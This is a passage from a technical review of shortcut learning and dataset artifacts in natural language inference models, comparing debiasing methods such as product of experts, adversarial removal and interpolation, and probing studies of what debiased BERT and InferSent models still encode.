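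They also tested the method on a planted shortcut. In 20,000 MNLI examples, they put a digit in front of each hypothesis. The digit indicated the correct label with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, but in the test data it was random. Once p reached 0.6, ordinary training lost accuracy faster than product of experts. As p approached 1, product of experts failed as well, because too few training examples had a wrong digit.

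The table below shows the results on real artifacts, in percent, averaged over six runs. The HANS average is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Model | MNLI matched | HANS entailed | HANS non-entailed | HANS average | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 | 77.0 |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 | 76.5 |
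| BERT, mixed loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 77.6 |

Accuracy on non-entailed pairs more than doubled, a gain of 29.7 points (reported as 24 in the paper's text). But accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 17 points, so the average rose by only 6.4. Accuracy also fell by 3 points on ordinary MNLI and did not improve on the hard subset.

The mixed loss adds the ordinary training loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss. It recovered most of the lost MNLI accuracy and kept most of the gain in the HANS average. A weak learner sees both sentences, so it learns some real inference along with the shortcuts. Product of experts discourages the main model from learning either, and the mixed loss partly offsets this. In a transfer test from SNLI, pure product of experts lost 3.1 points on the hard subset, while the mixed loss gained 0.8.

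A stronger "weak" learner makes this problem much worse. When the weak learner had 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs, 3% on entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. The larger learner was right about so many training examples that the main model learned mostly from the ones it got wrong, which can include mislabeled examples. Sanh and colleagues found that the weak learner's confident errors fall mainly in a group that earlier research had linked to labeling mistakes.

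The hand-built model did better than the weak learner on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence from Wikipedia. FEVER's symmetric test set pairs claims and evidence so that the label can't be predicted from the wording of the claim alone. On this set, product of experts with a claim-only model scored 66.3%, against 60.0% for the weak learner and 55% to 56% for ordinary training. If the artifact is known, it can still be worth building a model of it.

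Other researchers had similar ideas at the same time. Prasetya Utama, Nafise Sadat Moosavi and Iryna Gurevych (2020) used a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 examples as their weak model, and got 86.1% on entailed HANS pairs and 55.2% on non-entailed ones. Also in 2020, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed training a small and a large model together.

### Better inference or a new tendency

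A higher score on HANS may mean only that the model answers "entailment" less often when the words match. In an extreme case, the model trained with the 41-million-parameter learner scores 97% on non-entailed pairs but averages 50% on HANS, the same as guessing. Hard subsets have a similar weakness, since a model can improve its score on them just by avoiding the answer that the hypothesis suggests.

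Indiscriminate reluctance to answer "entailment" doesn't by itself explain the main result of Sanh and colleagues. If the ordinary BERT model had switched a random 17% of its "entailment" answers on HANS, its score on entailed pairs would also have fallen to 81.1%, but its score on non-entailed pairs would have risen only to 39.4%, not 56.4%. The new model was therefore better at telling the two kinds apart. However, the ordinary model might also have done better than random switching if it was already less confident in its "entailment" answers on non-entailed pairs. Testing this would require raising the confidence it needs to answer "entailment" until it also scored 81.1% on entailed pairs.

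Tests unrelated to the targeted artifact are more informative. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, trained BERT-base on MNLI with both older methods and tested it on HANS and on a separate collection of stress tests:

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 |
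| Weak learner | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| Interpolation | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 |

Product of experts and the weak learner gained 7 to 9 points on HANS but nothing on the stress tests, which supports the objection. The gains that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found on ten other datasets are evidence against it, but most were small.

### Later methods and larger models

The last row of the table is interpolation, proposed by Korakakis and colleagues. It also uses TinyBERT to find the hard examples, where shortcuts fail. It then mixes up to half of the internal representation of a hard example into that of each easy example with the same label, rather than giving the easy examples less weight. This weakens the shortcut signal that reaches the main model while still letting the model learn from every example. Unlike the older methods, interpolation improved results on both HANS and the stress tests,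 and it lowered the MNLI score by only 0.3 points.

Román Jaimes instead changed the data, using a language model to edit SNLI premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. This makes phrases in the hypothesis like "nobody is" useless as clues to the label. Other language models checked the edited examples. After further training on these pairs and a changing sample of ordinary SNLI, ELECTRA-Small labeled both versions correctly in 81.0% of pairs, up from 63.5%, while its SNLI accuracy fell by one point. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of examples.

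*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that its method barely lowers accuracy on SNLI (from 89.3% to 89.1%) and reduces agreement with a hypothesis-only model (from 49.85% to 45.0%). The method gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, whether or not it is right, rather than multiplying predictions as the title suggests. The drop in agreement is hard to interpret because a perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, and Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Without a test on HANS or a hard subset, these results are weak evidence that the method helps.

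Belinkov also applied the idea to social bias. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) trained a second classifier to predict, from the main model's representations, whether the main model would get an example right. The method assumed that if the classifier could do this without information about the task, the main model was using a shortcut, so it reduced the example's weight using debiased focal loss. It needs no labels for race or gender, but its effect was modest. On sentiment classification of tweets, the gap between two dialect groups in how often BERT recognized the correct label fell from 0.267 to 0.240. It fell to 0.124 when the classifier predicted the group directly. On predicting occupations from biographies, the same measure of the gender gap did not improve for BERT, though some other measures did.

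Larger models rely less on word overlap even without such methods. Korakakis and colleagues tested T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. After ordinary training, it scored 78.9% on HANS, more than BERT-base did with any of the methods they compared. Interpolation raised T5-3B's score to 84.5%.

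## What debiased models still encode

A model that gets more HANS pairs right after debiasing may have stopped encoding word overlap, or it may still encode overlap but give it less weight. The test score doesn't show which, and the difference matters when someone reuses part of the model. Researchers used InferSent, for example, to produce general-purpose sentence encodings, and a new classifier trained on those encodings can pick up any artifact still in them.

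To check what a debiased model still encodes, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's internal representations while keeping the model frozen. If the probe can predict some property of the input, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation, the representations carry information about that property.

### New classifiers on a frozen encoder

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI with each of their two gradient-reversal methods. They then froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the NLI label from the encoded hypothesis alone.

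Training with an added hypothesis-only classifier left the artifacts in the encoder. The added classifier did poorly by the end of training, which made the method seem to work, but a new classifier trained on the same encoder scored almost as high as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The encoder had changed just enough to make the first classifier fail. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg had reported a similar failure in 2018, when they tried to remove demographic information from text classifiers.

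Even an untrained encoder with random weights scored 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The likely source is the word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. These came from earlier training on other text, and InferSent's training never updated them, so a word like "nobody" entered every encoder in the same form. A score of about 63% is therefore not evidence that an encoder learned the artifact from SNLI. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that future methods should change the embeddings too.

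Swapping in random premises removed more of the bias. With stronger settings, the new classifier scored below the random encoder baseline. But even the setting that did best on validation data lowered SNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 78.3%.

### How far models follow single words

Belinkov and colleagues also computed how often each model predicts contradiction when the hypothesis contains each of ten words strongly associated with that label. Contradictions make up 88% of the examples with "sleeping", but the ordinary InferSent model's score for the word was 0.24. For "Nobody", the figures were 100% and 0.42. They took this to suggest that single words may have little influence on the model.

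These scores may not measure what their description says. A perfect NLI model would label 88% of the "sleeping" examples as contradictions. If InferSent did so for only 24%, it got at least 64% of the examples wrong, which is surprising for a model with 84% accuracy overall.

It is also unclear whether a higher or lower score would be better. With 40% of the premises swapped, the scores for all ten words fell by 43% to 88%. With all of them swapped, the score for "sleeping" rose by 81%. Since most of these examples are contradictions, a model that predicts contradiction less often could be making more mistakes.

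Work on later models suggests the opposite. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that studies estimating each input word's contribution to a prediction found that BERT-type models do rely on negations and function words in the hypothesis.

### Training against several classifiers at once

If an encoder can still carry the artifact when one hypothesis-only classifier fails to detect it, an obvious remedy is to train against more classifiers. In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), Stacey, Minervini and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI against up to 20 of these adversaries and averaged their reversed gradients. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on the encoded hypotheses, and reported the best score. The table gives this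 score in percent for encodings of different lengths.

| Numbers per encoding | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| 512 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 52 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 53 |

Bias was harder to remove from longer encodings. Belinkov and colleagues had used 2,048-dimensional encodings and one adversary, the combination that removed the least bias. Twenty adversaries removed more at that length, but a classifier could still predict the label from the encodings with 53% accuracy, far above the one third expected from guessing.

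The adversaries in the table and the new classifiers were all linear, so they could only add up weighted inputs. When Stacey and colleagues trained non-linear classifiers on the frozen encodings, they scored 66%, the same as a linear classifier scores without any debiasing. The artifacts had mostly moved to a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. Training against non-linear adversaries lowered the non-linear classifiers' score only to 60% or 62%.

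Stacey and colleagues also report that removing more of the artifact improved accuracy on other datasets. Across SNLI and twelve other test sets, the average gain over ordinary training was 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 with twenty. But most of the 2.5-point gain comes from FN+ and SPR, where accuracy rose by 12 and 14 points but stayed below the majority-class baseline. On the remaining eleven sets, the average gain was 0.6 points. The statistically significant gain of about 1.6 points on the hard subset of SNLI is better evidence.

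### Measuring how easily a probe finds an artifact

A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because with enough training data the probe may learn a property that the representations barely express. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) report that a probe for parts of speech was 97.5% accurate on one layer of the language model ELMo. When they assigned each word an arbitrary part of speech, so that the probe could only memorize the assignments, it still reached 91.9%.

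They therefore measure *description length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without using a probe, which takes one bit per label if there are two equally common labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with 90% confidence takes about 0.15 bits. After each block, Alice and Bob retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has the full set.

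If the property is easy to read from the representations, the probe becomes accurate after a few blocks and the total is small. *Compression* compares this total with the cost of sending every label without a probe:

compression = (n × log₂ K) / (bits actually sent)

Here n is the number of labels to send and K is the number of different labels. A value of 1 means that the probe does not help. In the ELMo example, compression was 53 for the real parts of speech and 10 for the arbitrary ones, a much clearer difference than in accuracy.

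### Debiasing made artifacts easier to find

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov used this measure on BERT models trained with and without debiasing. Their linear probes had to answer one of three questions about a sentence pair:

- **Negation:** does the hypothesis contain any of 27 negative words, such as "no", "never" or "isn't"?
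- **Overlap:** does every word of the hypothesis occur in the premise?
- **Subsequence:** does the hypothesis appear in the premise as an unbroken string of words?

In each probing dataset, the answer was yes for half the pairs. The debiasing methods were product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization. In confidence regularization, the main model learns to imitate an ordinary BERT model whose predictions are made less certain wherever a limited model is confident. The limited model was a hand-built model, the weak learner TinyBERT, or a BERT model trained on a small sample. Some limited models were trained first and then frozen, while others were trained together with the main model.

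The table shows the results for overlap on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column is accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs built to test overlap.

| Training | Limited model | Compression | HANS, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary NLI training | – | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, frozen | 3.6 | 63.5 |
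| Product of experts | hand-built, trained together | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | hand-built, trained together | 4.0 | 67.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | small-sample BERT, frozen | 4.1 | 57.1 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, trained together | 4.2 | 73.1 |
| Confidence regularization | small-sample BERT, frozen | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT, frozen | 4.8 | 75.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT, trained together | 4.9 | 74.0 |

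Ordinary NLI training already makes overlap easier to extract than it is from pretrained BERT, and all eight debiased models make it easier still. Encoding a label takes 0.31 bits on average at a compression of 3.2, and 0.20 bits at 4.9. In a separate test, Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened debiased focal loss by raising its exponent γ from 1 to 4, and compression rose with it.

They also computed the correlation between a debiased model's compression and its improvement on the matching test set. They used HANS for overlap and subsequence, and the hard subsets or FEVER's symmetric set for negation. The number of models is in parentheses.

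| Artifact | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.76 (6) | −0.26 (7) | 0.29 (7) |
| Overlap | 0.75 (7) | 0.36 (8) | – |
| Subsequence | 0.67 (7) | 0.63 (8) | – |

Six of the seven correlations are positive. With so few models, none is significant at the 5% level, though the one for overlap on SNLI comes very close. The comparison with ordinary training is stronger evidence than the ranking among debiased models.

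On SNLI, a debiased model's accuracy on challenge examples did not always rise with compression, which measures how easily the artifact can be extracted from the model. Confidence regularization raised accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%, while compression for overlap fell from 4.6 to 4.2. Debiased focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT also improved accuracy on HANS while lowering compression. For negation, the same combination raised compression from 3.5 to 5.1 but left accuracy on the hard subset at 80.5%.

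### Encoding an artifact and using it

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that current debiasing methods improve predictions but do not remove the bias from the model's representations. They add that it is not necessarily bad if the bias becomes easier to extract. Negation and overlap are real properties of the sentences, and a model that ignores the word "not" cannot do inference properly. Their probes test whether the model encodes such a property, whereas the classifiers in the 2019 experiment tested whether the label could be predicted from the hypothesis encoding.

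A model may also need to represent an artifact to discount it. Debiasing gives the most weight to examples where the shortcut fails, such as non-entailed pairs with high overlap. A model could get these right by recognizing high overlap and then treating the pair differently, which would make overlap easier to extract from its representations. The test with increasing γ fits this explanation. Confidence regularization on SNLI shows that debiasing doesn't always make the artifact easier to extract, though its compression of 4.2 is still well above the 2.2 of pretrained BERT.

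A probe may find information that the model does not use. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) calls this a main limitation because researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows only a correlation between the model's representations and the property it predicts. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated the problem by training models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was useless for the task, but a probe could still predict it from the trained models' representations.

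Such incidental encoding cannot fully explain the rise in compression. The ordinary and debiased models started from the same BERT and trained on the same examples, so the change in training must have caused it. A general improvement in the representations doesn't explain the rise well either, because compression for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, mostly stayed within the variation between runs. Belinkov also cites a 2021 finding by Charles Lovering and colleagues that models tend to make predictions consistent with properties that are easy to extract, as measured by description length.

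An intervention can distinguish between these explanations better than a probe can. A researcher removes information about overlap from the representation and checks whether the predictions change. If they stay the same, the model was not using that information. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 for parts of speech and other grammatical properties in a language model, and found that a property can be easy to probe for but matter little to the predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov did not intervene on their debiased models, so their results don't establish which explanation is correct.

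### Causal tests of shortcuts

Changing the input is another way to test what a model uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o look for superficial patterns in MNLI examples and write each one as a short piece of code, such as a check for negation words in the hypothesis. Statistical filters reduced 625 candidates to ten patterns that predict a label. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as one the classifier uses if removing it reliably lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than three points on average.

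BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa used six. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average, and reducing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15 points. These figures are upper limits on the effect of a single pattern, because an edit often removed several patterns at once. A person who checked 50 of the rewritten NLI pairs found that 45 had clearly kept their label.

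The pattern most strongly linked to a label, a word like "always" in the premise combined with one like "never" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. This example is weak support, since the test had only 27 pairs and the average drop was still 7.4 points. The three patterns that only BERT used are better evidence.

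One of their debiasing experiments shows that a model can rely less on an artifact while still encoding it as strongly as before. They froze BERT's encoder and retrained only the final classifier, on data in which each pattern was equally common with every label. The representations didn't change, so any probe would have found as much as before, but the effect of removing the patterns shrank by 62%. With product of experts, which retrains the whole model, it shrank by 52%, though this result varied widely between runs.

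However, relying less on the patterns did not make BERT better at inference. Retraining the final classifier lowered its MNLI score by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness. Product of experts lowered the score by about a point and raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried removing the patterns from the representations with LEACE, a method that erases the directions a linear classifier could use to detect them. BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. The erased directions evidently also carried information that BERT needed for the task, so it is hard to attribute a change in its answers to the artifact alone.
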